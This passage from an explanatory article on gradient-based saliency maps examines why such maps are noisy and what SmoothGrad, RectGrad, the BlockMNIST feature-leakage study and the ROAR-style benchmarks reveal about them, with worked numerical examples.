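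Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this identity. In the zigzag model, the signed derivatives average to 3, but their magnitudes average to (13.24 + 7.24)/2 = 10.24, which mostly measures the size of the zigzag. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average and note that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed M. A program that takes absolute values first can keep the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove.

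If a pixel's derivative in each copy is a stable part plus an independent fluctuation with standard deviation s, averaging n copies reduces the fluctuation's standard deviation to s/√n. This is 32% of s for 10 copies, 14% for 50 and 10% for 100, which fits the observation that using more than 50 copies brings little visible gain. If the fluctuation starts out five times as large as the stable part, averaging 50 copies reduces it to 0.7 times the stable part, so the stable pattern begins to show. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a formal result with the same 1/√n rate for SmoothGrad, in which the error also depends on the largest size the gradient can reach.

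The 14% holds only if the fluctuations are independent between copies. When the noise is too weak to switch any ReLU, all 50 maps are identical and averaging does nothing. Averaging also doesn't remove speckle that is the same in every copy. For example, the neighbouring leaf pixels in the previous section keep their derivatives of 5 and −5 under any amount of noise. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, criticises existing theory for assuming that noise changes attribution strength at each location independently, and studies how noise can also distort the pattern spatially. If a bright edge is a pixel further left in one copy and a pixel further right in another, averaging blurs it.

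### The evidence from 200 images

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for the visual comparison described earlier, so they looked for highlights on the object instead of the background. For images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's to see whether each class's highlights fell on the matching animal. They judged SmoothGrad better at this too.

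Better-looking maps are weak evidence for the proposed cause, because averaging would smooth a map even if the fluctuations were a real part of how the network works. Wang and colleagues' box test, described earlier, also suggests that SmoothGrad mostly reduces speckle, since it barely raised the share of the map inside the object's box.

In an experiment that bears more directly on the cause, they added noise to the images during training. The network's ordinary gradient maps became cleaner, both for handwritten digits and for Inception-v3, and combining noisy training with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. We would expect this if noisy training makes the score less jagged. But noisy training also changes which features the network learns, as does adversarial training, which produces clearer maps too.

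Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. Their explanation of noise in terms of fluctuating derivatives doesn't account for this, and they left the reason open. They called the explanation a conjecture and asked for evidence for or against it. Two years later, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* objected that nobody had rigorously verified it, and made the same objection to the saturation explanation.

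### Shattered gradients in a network with one input

Theoretical support seemed to come from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), in which Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues tried to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. Such networks are useless as classifiers, but their derivatives can be plotted for every input. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

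With one hidden layer, the derivatives looked like brown noise, a random walk in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. This happens because raising the input to this network switches units on one after another, and each new unit adds its random output weight to the derivative. Nearby inputs share most of their active units, so they have similar derivatives.

With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise because the derivative at each grid point was practically unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

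Their theorem explains the loss of correlation by counting paths. A path goes from the input to the output through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The derivative is the sum of the weights of all paths whose units are active. Let each of L layers have N units, and draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. For one input, half the units in each layer are active, so there are (N/2)ᴸ active paths. The weight of each path has variance (2/N)ᴸ, and different paths are uncorrelated. The variance of the derivative is therefore

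(N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1.

Two inputs have correlated derivatives only through the paths that are active for both. The theorem assumes that a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both inputs, as if each unit flipped a fair coin separately for each input. That leaves (N/4)ᴸ shared paths, so the covariance is

(N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

Since both variances are 1, this covariance is also the correlation. Each layer halves it, because only half of the units active for one input are active for the other. The correlation is about 0.001 at 10 layers and 0.00000006 at 24.

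The share isn't always a quarter, as assumed above. Balduzzi and colleagues measured it in 100 random networks. It averaged a quarter in networks with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's input to have mean zero and variance one across a batch of examples. Without batch normalisation, the share rose with depth, and by layer 50 a unit was typically on for every input or off for every input. Units that never switch can't make the derivative jump, so some form of centring is part of the cause, and the 24-layer network that produced white noise did use centring.

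Gradients shatter less in residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so a path can either bypass a layer or go through it. In the path count, the bypass contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance, while the route through the layer contributes 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. After L layers the variance is 2ᴸ and the covariance is (3/2)ᴸ, so the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ. This still falls quickly, from 0.06 at 10 layers to 0.001 at 24.

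Batch normalisation makes a much bigger difference in residual networks. It rescales the signal passing through each layer to the same size, while the signal carried by the skip connections keeps growing, so each further layer changes the total less. The change also depends on a factor β that multiplies the layer's output before it is added to the skip signal. The variance grows only to 1 + β²(L − 1), and the correlation falls roughly as one over the square root of that. At 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give a correlation of 0.1 for β = 1 and 0.7 for β = 0.1, compared with one indistinguishable from zero for a plain network of that depth.

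| Network with random weights | Correlation formula | 24 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.00000006 | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/√(1 + 0.01(L − 1)) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The proofs cover fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed gradients for batches of 256 images. In two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. This structure soon disappeared as plain networks got deeper, but it was still visible in a 50-layer residual network with β = 0.1.

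### From pairs of images to neighbouring pixels

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* applies this result to saliency maps, arguing that gradient-based explanations are noisy because the gradient changes much faster than the prediction. The theorem leaves several gaps in explaining the gazelle's map.

The theorem applies to networks with random weights, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but don't say by how much. Their paper contains no saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether enough shattering remains after training to be visible in them.

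The coin-flip assumption also doesn't suit near-identical images, which leave most ReLUs in the same state. If a share c of the units active for one image are also active for the other, the same path count gives a correlation of cᴸ. After 24 layers, the correlation is still 0.79 with c = 0.99 and 0.29 with c = 0.95. The theorem's figure applies only with c = 0.5. The correlation for the gazelle therefore depends on how many ReLUs switch along the short path, which the experiment didn't record. The one-input networks cover nearby inputs, since the white noise appeared between neighbouring grid points. The CIFAR-10 test mostly compared unrelated photographs, and a low correlation between the gradients for a frog and a truck is no defect, since one would hope for different maps.

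The largest gap is that shattering is a change in one derivative between two images, while speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the owl score depends only on the photograph's average brightness m and equals 3m plus a hundredth of the zigzag from above. The derivatives are shattered, since changing the average by 0.001 flips their sign, but every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is a uniform grey. Now suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with random weights. The map is pure speckle, but the derivatives are the same for every photograph, so SmoothGrad leaves them unchanged.

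In a fully connected network with random weights, paths that start at different pixels have uncorrelated weights. The derivatives of neighbouring pixels are therefore uncorrelated at any depth, even with one hidden layer, where the gradients aren't shattered, so the saliency map is speckled before any training. In a convolutional network, the same small filters are applied to neighbouring pixels, and how similar the pixels' derivatives are depends on those filters and how training has changed them.

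Shattering can explain the speckle only if a slight change to the photograph changes neighbouring pixels' derivatives by different amounts, and these changes are large compared with the part of the map that stays the same. One could test this directly by subtracting the maps of two near-identical images and checking whether the difference is speckled. SmoothGrad provides indirect evidence that it often is. If the average of 50 maps has visibly less speckle than a single map, much of the single map's speckle must have varied between the copies of the photograph. But those copies had visible grain, so this doesn't show that invisible changes would have been enough to alter the speckle.

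*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) addresses the missing step by examining whether the speckle is noise or comes from the network's structure. It derives a formal connection between the sharpness of the network's function and high spatial frequencies in the saliency map. The sharp corner of the ReLU is central to this explanation.

### Other explanations of why SmoothGrad works

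Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reject the idea that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand the derivative of pixel i around the photograph in powers of the noise. Odd powers average to zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely, and the even powers leave

M̂ᵢ(x) ≈ Mᵢ(x) + (σ²/2) × Σⱼ ∂²Mᵢ/∂xⱼ² + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on.

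The result is the ordinary gradient map plus a series of higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues see no term in it that corresponds to smoothing, and they conjecture that higher derivatives are connected with sensible explanations.

Their algebra is compatible with the blurred network, however, and the conclusion about smoothing doesn't follow. Suppose a pixel's derivative ripples as sin(kx). Its second derivative is −k² sin(kx), its fourth is k⁴ sin(kx), and the series adds up to

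(1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …) × sin(kx) = e^(−k²σ²/2) × sin(kx).

When kσ = 2, the blur reduces the ripple to 14% of its height. The higher-derivative terms in the series produce this reduction, so the series is another way of writing the blur.

The series also assumes a smooth score. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, all higher derivatives of a logit are zero, so according to the formula, SmoothGrad would change nothing. It does change the result because the gradient jumps between pieces, which a Taylor series at one point can't capture. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are smooth only in pieces, and rely on results that networks can approximate smooth functions. But two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, as the zigzag shows. Seo and colleagues also say that computing the series for a real network is intractable, so they had no experiment to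 support it.

Their paper contains a finding that is harder to reconcile with the theory that the fluctuations are meaningless. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, maps the variance of each pixel's derivative over the noisy copies instead of the average. Seo and colleagues show that its series contains only higher derivatives, with no gradient term. For a ReLU network's logit, VarGrad gives a pixel zero unless a ReLU switching on or off changes that pixel's derivative. On Inception-v3, VarGrad's maps looked cleaner than the raw gradient and comparable with those of other attribution methods, which would be surprising if the fluctuations were meaningless. The fluctuations may simply be larger where the derivatives are larger, but even then their size seems to depend on what is in the picture.

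*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a third account, which treats SmoothGrad as a filter. Differentiation amplifies fast variation. If pixel p adds sin(p) to the score and pixel q adds 0.1 sin(50q), the ripple from q is a tenth as high, but its derivative reaches 5, compared with 1 for p. SmoothGrad's noise suppresses fast variation most. With σ = 0.01, q's derivative still reaches 4.4, so q can be brighter than p. With σ = 0.1, q's derivative almost vanishes while p's hardly changes, so p is brighter. Neither setting is correct, because each shows a different part of the same function.

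Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a user can reverse the ranking of pixels by changing the noise level, and they propose choosing the level by a fixed mathematical criterion instead of by taste. Their main results concern a variant that squares the derivatives before averaging. The filter account is harder to accept for that variant, because the average square of the derivative of sin(kx) stays near k²/2 however strong the noise is, so fast ripples don't disappear. For the signed average, the filter account agrees with the blurred network. The filter account also has the same gap as the shattering argument, because its frequencies describe how the score varies with the value of one pixel, not how the map varies across the image.

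SmoothGrad might also help for reasons unrelated to rapid fluctuations. Smilkov and colleagues mention that noise may affect some textures more than others. Noise that hides the fine detail of leaves may leave an owl's outline intact, and the average map would then show what the network responds to in noisy images of owls. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* cites a related criticism, that the noisy copies are unlike the images the network was trained on.

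The saturated owl from the previous section provides another possible reason. Its score stops rising once the two cues add up to 1. If both cues are at 0.55, the score is just inside the flat range and the raw derivatives are zero. With noise of 0.2 on each cue, their sum falls below 1 in 36% of the copies, and in those copies each derivative is 1. Averaging over the copies, SmoothGrad gives each cue 0.36. The owl reappears in the map even though the model has only one kink and its derivatives don't fluctuate rapidly.

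## The random-patch experiment: gradient on pixels that carry no information

In a photograph of an owl in a tree, the leaves may help the network identify the class. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* therefore used pixels that certainly carry no information about the class. The researchers covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a new network on the altered images. Since the patch never varied, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart, yet the gradient maps were not zero there.

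The network was small, with four convolution layers followed by two fully connected ones. It reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on the original images. The patch hides almost a tenth of each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, which could explain the small drop.

The researchers ask readers to look at only 8 × 8 of the patch's pixels, because the first layer's filters are 3 × 3 and some of them straddle the edge of the patch. If the patch's columns are numbered 1 to 10, a pixel in column 9 or 10 shares at least one filter position with column 11, which belongs to the photograph. The filter positions that include column 8 reach no further than column 10. The same holds for the rows, which leaves 8 × 8 pixels whose first-layer units take input only from the patch. Any gradient on the other pixels might come from a filter that compares the patch with the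 photograph next to it. This precaution covers only the first layer, since later layers mix the patch with its surroundings.

A nonzero gradient could still be tiny, and a second measurement gives limited evidence of its size. The researchers added up the absolute attribution that several methods put on the patch for the test images. DeepLIFT and their own method, RectGrad, put little there, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all put "non-trivial amounts" there. Before measuring, the researchers had cut the weaker values from the other methods' maps to make them as sparse as RectGrad's, so any gradient left on the patch must have been among the stronger values in the map. But this comparison only ranks the methods against each other. Determining whether the patch was brighter or dimmer than an average part of the image would require comparing its share of the total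 gradient with its 9.8% share of the pixels.

### Why training leaves gradient on a constant patch

A patch that never changes is an unusual kind of irrelevant feature. Suppose a linear model has two patch pixels with the fixed values 0.8 and 0.6, and their weights start at the random values 0.3 and −0.5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so every training step adds some multiple of (0.8, 0.6) to the pair of weights. The starting weights can be split into two parts:

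(0.3, −0.5) = −0.06 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.58 × (0.6, −0.8).

Training can change the −0.06 but not the 0.58, because the second direction is at right angles to every training step. The derivatives on the patch therefore always keep a random remainder of about (0.35, −0.46). This remainder adds nothing to the score as long as the patch stays the same, since 0.35 × 0.8 and −0.46 × 0.6 cancel.

The real experiment was more complicated because the researchers used Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and because a convolutional network applies the same filters to the patch and the rest of the image. Still, having a zero derivative on pixels that never vary doesn't lower the training loss.

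Irrelevant pixels that do vary are another matter. If a linear model puts a weight v on an irrelevant pixel with variance s², the pixel adds v²s² to the average squared error, so training pushes the weight towards zero. For a constant patch, s² is zero and so is the pressure. The random-patch experiment therefore shows that gradient can fall on uninformative pixels, but under conditions that make this especially easy. (BlockMNIST, the subject of the next section, moves the uninformative block from image to image.)

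The researchers took their results to refute the idea, raised by Smilkov and colleagues, that speckled maps truthfully describe what the network does. But repainting the patch in the two-pixel model would change the score, so the map accurately shows that the score is sensitive to the patch, even though the patch played no part in telling one image from another. To find out how much this sensitivity matters in practice, one could replace the patch in the trained network's test images with new random values and count how many predictions change.

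### Removing the background inside the network

The second experiment used 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, all correctly classified. The researchers marked which pixels belonged to the object. They then blanked out the activations at background positions in the network's intermediate layers, a few at a time in random order, and repeated this 50 times. At each stage they recorded the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other nine.

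On average, the margin stayed positive even as the background activations disappeared. The researchers concluded that the predicted class doesn't change for most images and that most background activations are irrelevant to the decision. This is better evidence about photographs than the patch experiment, because real backgrounds vary and could have been informative.

However, the average margin can be positive even when most images are misclassified. If 40 images had a margin of 10 and 60 had a margin of −1, the average would be 3.4. Random removal also fails to reveal activations whose effects cancel. Suppose 100 background activations feed the margin directly, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Removing 50 at random leaves the average margin unchanged, although in a single trial the margin would typically change by about 0.5.

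The division between object and background also becomes less exact in deeper layers. In this network, a unit in the fourth convolution layer takes input from a region 14 pixels wide, almost half the width of the image. A unit at an object position can therefore hold information about the background, and blanking out its neighbours doesn't remove that information. The experiment suggests only that the network can usually do without the units at background positions, not that it can do without the background.

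### From open ReLUs to a noisy map

The researchers had expected the convolution layers to filter out most of the background, but when they displayed the layers' activations as images, they found plenty of background in every layer. From these experiments, they conclude that saliency maps are noisy for an almost trivial reason: irrelevant features open ReLUs on the forward pass, so gradient reaches irrelevant pixels on the backward pass.

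But gradient also reaches the owl only through open ReLUs. An open ReLU explains why a leaf pixel's derivative isn't exactly zero, but not why it should be as large as that of a pixel on the owl's face. If an active leaf unit has an outgoing weight of 0.001, its pixels will be almost black in the map. Open ReLUs also don't explain why neighbouring pixels should differ.

The claim that networks don't filter out irrelevant features also rests on activations in a small network, which the researchers judged by eye. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reached a different conclusion about VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They used backward rules that, like RectGrad, block some of the gradient. When they started the backward pass from a middle layer's activations, the branches behind a bird were visible. When they started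 from the output, the branches and leaves disappeared but the bird's edges remained. They infer that the background fails to activate units in the higher layers. This is also a judgement by eye, but it suggests that a larger network may filter more than the small one did. Yet Wang and colleagues ran the box test described earlier on the same network and found most of the gradient outside the object's box, so filtering in the higher layers evidently doesn't keep the plain gradient off the background.

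*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* explains the size of the background gradient with a second step, noise accumulation. The researchers displayed the gradient at successive layers of Inception-v4, a deep network trained on ImageNet. The background's gradient was small compared with the object's in the high layers, but by the time it reached the pixels, it was strong enough to cover even the uniform background behind a lighter. They argue that backpropagation multiplies the gradient repeatedly, so the noise grows exponentially.

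Multiplication alone can't be the whole reason, because it also enlarges the object's gradient. Suppose that in some high layer the object has a gradient of 1 and the background 0.05. If each of the six layers below doubles both, they become 64 and 3.2, and the object is still 20 times as bright. For the background to match the object, each layer has to multiply the background's gradient by about 1.65 times as much as the object's. The researchers observed that the background does catch up but didn't explain why its gradient grows faster.

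Part of the growth may come from how the gradients are displayed. The pictures of the hidden layers show the average over all channels (the separate feature maps that make up a layer). If the average keeps the signs, a background position with gradients of +0.5 and −0.5 in two channels looks black, which hides noise that is already there. The next layer down multiplies the two gradients by different weights, so they no longer cancel and the position looks bright.

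### RectGrad as a test of the explanation

If the noise travels through irrelevant units, closing those units during the backward pass should remove it. This is the idea behind RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient. Where an ordinary backward pass only requires a unit's activation a to be positive, RectGrad lets the gradient through only if

a × R > τ,

where R is the gradient arriving at the unit and τ is a threshold. The product estimates how much the unit adds to the class score. The user chooses a percentile q, and the method sets τ in each layer so that only units above that percentile pass. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards anything negative.

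The researchers illustrate the rule with the score a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, plus a constant, and the activations 3, 2, 1 and 0. With q = 74, only the unit with the highest product passes.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product | Ordinary backward pass | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 | open | blocked |
| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 | open | open |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 | open | blocked |
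| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 | blocked | blocked |

RectGrad blocks a₃ because it counts against the class, even though a₃ affects the score more than any other unit. This is deliberate, but it means the method also removes relevant features. For example, it would remove a leaf that the model subtracts to cancel the sunlight.

RectGrad's maps on ImageNet had almost no background noise, and on CIFAR-10 they put less attribution outside the object than other methods' maps did. A comparison with thresholding the finished gradient map supports the accumulation argument. Removing the lowest 95% of that map's values did not produce the same result, so some background values were as high as the object's by the time the gradient reached the pixels. The noise was easier to separate in the higher layers.

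The researchers also tested how well each method ranked pixels. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. On a summary score where lower is better, the plain gradient got 0.557, no better than a random ranking at 0.556. RectGrad got 0.539, but gradient times input got 0.541, so most of RectGrad's gain may come from multiplying by the pixel values. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, RectGrad had a much clearer lead, with 0.338 against 0.418 for gradient times input, 0.444 for a random ranking and 0.446 for the plain gradient. RectGrad seems good at finding pixels that a network doesn't need. But because the researchers retrained the networks, the test measures what information the pixels contain and gives little evidence of what the original network responded to.

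A clean map is weak evidence for the explanation because the user controls how clean it is by setting RectGrad's threshold. For photographs of cabbage butterflies, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the flowers and grass around the insect, while those above the 95th left mainly the spots on its wings. The researchers used the 98th percentile for most of their comparisons. Blocking nearly every unit in every layer will make a map sparse whether or not those units were irrelevant. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad becomes Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the image, and Guided Backpropagation has a known tendency to reproduce the photograph. Zheng and colleagues argue that RectGrad has the same tendency because both methods add up the weights of active units, and those weights tend to point towards the input.

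Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raise a more serious objection in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that RectGrad's maps don't depend on the parameters of the network's later layers. Those layers determine the class, so a method that doesn't use their parameters can hardly identify which features were irrelevant to the class. The RectGrad researchers had reported that their maps did respond to the class, because the maps changed when they altered an image slightly to fool the network. But such an alteration can also switch ReLUs on or off in the early layers, which would change the map even if the later layers had no effect on it.

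RectGrad's final step, multiplying by the pixel values, can hide informative pixels. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) in effect reversed the random-patch experiment. They added a black square to 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect it, reaching 99.8% accuracy. The square was the only informative part of the image, yet RectGrad gave every pixel in it a zero because black was coded as zero. Many ImageNet networks code mid-grey as zero instead, and Brocki and Chung show that RectGrad then suppresses the plumage of great grey owls. They recommend leaving out the multiplication and keeping the thresholds, but they concede that a noisy map may accurately reflect how the model behaves.

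### The leaves and the sky behind the owl

A convolutional network can put gradient on a featureless background such as a clear sky. Suppose a first-layer filter detects differences between neighbouring pixels p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, with units ReLU(p₁ − p₂ + 0.1), ReLU(p₂ − p₃ + 0.1) and ReLU(p₃ − p₄ + 0.1). On a uniform sky, the differences are zero, but the constant 0.1 keeps all three units active. If the gradients reaching these units from later layers are 3, 1 and 4, the four pixels get derivatives of 3, −2, 3 and −4, which alternate in sign even though the pixels are identical. With a constant of −0.1, all three units would be inactive and the sky would be black in the map.

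The gradient measures the network's sensitivity to a faint texture that the photograph doesn't contain. This resembles the random patch case, except that skies vary between photographs, so training may reduce the sensitivity if it causes errors.

The leaves are less like the patch. They differ in every photograph and switch many units on, so a network that responded to them at random would be less accurate. Some of the gradient on them may still be left over from the random starting weights, but some may arise because the network uses the leaves to cancel the light falling on the owl, and some because it learned to associate owls with trees from the training photographs. The experiment can't separate these sources, because a random patch can't be evidence for anything. The closest real counterpart to the patch would be a watermark in the corner of every training photograph, where a bright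 spot in the map wouldn't need to be explained by anything about owls.

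## The BlockMNIST experiment: gradient where the object could have been

The random patch sat in the same corner of every image, but in ordinary photographs the same part of the frame may show the object in one image and background in another. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset with this property, BlockMNIST, named after MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

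Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square crossed by two diagonals. The square has lines and edges, as a digit does, but it looks the same in both classes and so carries no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

An 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and a fully connected network each classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the pattern block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of both networks highlighted the pattern block as well as the digit.

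In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit was always in the top block. The researchers trained the same two kinds of network on it, and this time the pattern block was dark in the maps. The pattern block also contained a clearly smaller share of the highest-ranked pixels than in the first version. The contrast was the same when the networks classified 2 against 4, 3 against 7, or all ten digits.

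The pattern looks the same in both versions, so its lines can't explain why the gradient map highlights it in only one. The difference is that in the first version, other images have a digit in that position. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, meaning that an image's gradient map highlights the places where other images have informative features as well as the places where it has its own.

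This leakage makes sense because a network that has to find a 0 in either block must respond to a ring of bright pixels in either block. Brightening the pattern block along such a ring would raise the score for 0, and the derivatives there correctly reflect this. Blanking the block tests only whether the prediction changes without it, so it can miss an effect on the logits. If the correct logit leads the other by 10 and blanking the block reduces the lead to 6, the prediction stays the same. Shah and colleagues grant that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that someone looking at the map would conclude that the block was highly relevant.

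Convolutional networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top evidently learned to ignore digits at the bottom, which would explain why they don't leak even though they apply the same filters at the bottom as at the top. When Shah and colleagues tested these networks on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers explain that the digits lie close to the image border, which lets a network with a wide field of view distinguish the two positions.

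Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad at three noise levels also leaked: they highlighted both blocks. Occlusion did too. It covers small patches of the image and records how the score changes, without using derivatives, so leakage isn't limited to methods that measure infinitely small changes.

### Ten coordinates, five possible places

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In their smallest example, an image is a row of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign is the class. Its position among the five is random, and all the other numbers are zero. The last five never carry a signal in any image. One image of the positive class is

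x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The network in the theorem has one hidden layer, and its solution needs only two kinds of ReLU unit. If S stands for the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, the score is, up to a constant factor,

f = ReLU(1 + S) − ReLU(1 − S).

For the image above, S is 1 and the score is 2. For any image of the negative class, S is −1 and the score is −2, so the network makes no mistakes. The first five numbers affect the score only through their sum, so they all have the same derivative. The last five have a derivative of zero. The third number, which carries the whole signal, therefore gets one fifth of the total gradient, and the four empty places get the other four fifths. (At S = 1 the second ReLU is exactly at its corner, so the slope is 1 or 2 depending on convention, but it is equal for all five.)

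A network could also solve the task without leakage by using separate detectors for each place:

f = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.5)].

For the same image, the score is 0.5, and its derivative is 1 for the third number and 0 for all the others. Both networks classify every image correctly, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that leaks.

Training favours the summing network because it has a larger margin, which is the lowest score that any image gets in favour of its correct class. The theorem fixes the size of each unit's weights and averages the score over all units. Under these rules, the summing network has a margin of 0.204, while separate detectors reach 0.05 at best. A detector for one place and one sign contributes to the score for only one image in ten, whereas a summing unit contributes for half of all images, wherever the signal is.

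In the general theorem, each place is a block of pixels and the signal is a fixed pattern with a little noise. The gradient has the same size on every block that could hold the pattern and is zero on the rest. Within each block it has the pattern's shape, so the leaked gradient would resemble the digit rather than speckle.

The proof assumes that the network has one hidden layer with infinitely many units, that training adjusts both layers, and that the noise is small (below 0.01 for ten blocks). It uses an earlier result that gradient descent in such a network, if it converges, reaches a solution with the largest possible margin. It then shows that one such solution leaks in the way described, but not that every largest-margin solution does or that training will find this one. The researchers therefore trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number dataset. It reached 100%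 accuracy and put equal gradient on all five places. Nothing comparable exists for a ResNet, where the evidence is the BlockMNIST maps.

### Whether an ideal classifier would leak

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) divide each image into a signal, which depends on the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. They argue that the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the exact probability of each class for any image, lies entirely on the signal. If so, leakage is a defect of trained networks rather than a requirement of the task.

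Their argument assumes that we know which pixels of each image are signal. In the ten-number example, a classifier has to work that out from the image, and this changes the answer. Add a little independent noise with standard deviation σ to every number. The logarithm of the odds for the positive class is then

log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/σ²) − log Σⱼ exp(−xⱼ/σ²),

where both sums run over the five possible places. For the image x, the third term dominates the first sum, so the gradient of the first logarithm falls almost entirely on the third number. In the second sum, the third term nearly vanishes and the other four are equal, so its gradient is split among the four empty places. The two parts have the same total size. The ideal classifier thus puts half of its gradient on the true place and an eighth on each empty one.

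The second sum measures how well the image fits the negative class. The image would most plausibly belong to that class if a −1 were hidden in one of the empty places, so a number slightly below zero there is weak evidence for the class. Some leakage is therefore correct in this example, but the network in the theorem puts only a fifth of the gradient on the true place, when it should put half there.

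Srinivas and colleagues also concede that some datasets have no distractor in their sense, because with many classes and varied scenes, the background may be correlated with the class. BlockMNIST is designed to exclude this correlation, but a collection of owl photographs could contain it.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers don't know in advance which pixels of a photograph are informative, so they have to test a photograph's saliency map indirectly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It uses a trained network to compute a map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels, up to a chosen share of the image, with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy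 on the altered test images. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but skipping it gives misleading results. A ResNet-50 has 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy dropped to 0.5%, because the network had never seen such images. After retraining, accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

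The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet. Lower numbers mean that the ranking found more of what a network needs.

| Ranking of pixels | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient, with its sign | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Average of squared gradients over noisy copies | 41.55% | 11.09% |

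The gradient did worse than a random ranking, but it ranked pixels by signed derivative, so those with large negative derivatives came last. Ranking by squared derivatives, which gives the same order as the absolute values a gradient map normally uses, did slightly better than random. The CIFAR-10 test from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, described earlier, was also a ROAR test.

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether bright pixels matter more than dim ones, which a comparison with random pixels doesn't directly answer. Their version, DiffROAR, ranks each image's pixels by absolute derivative and makes two altered datasets. One keeps only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and the other keeps only the bottom 10%, with all other pixels set to zero. They train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second accuracy from the first. A positive result means the bright pixels predict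 the class better. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For fully connected networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers and about zero on pictures of clothes. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, it was negative whenever the datasets kept less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest derivatives predicted the class worse than those with the smallest. The ranking was also of little use in three other convolutional networks, but when the datasets kept 20% of the pixels, it was reversed in only one of them. The results there were less extreme, at about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, +2 for Inception-v3 and +1 for VGG-11.

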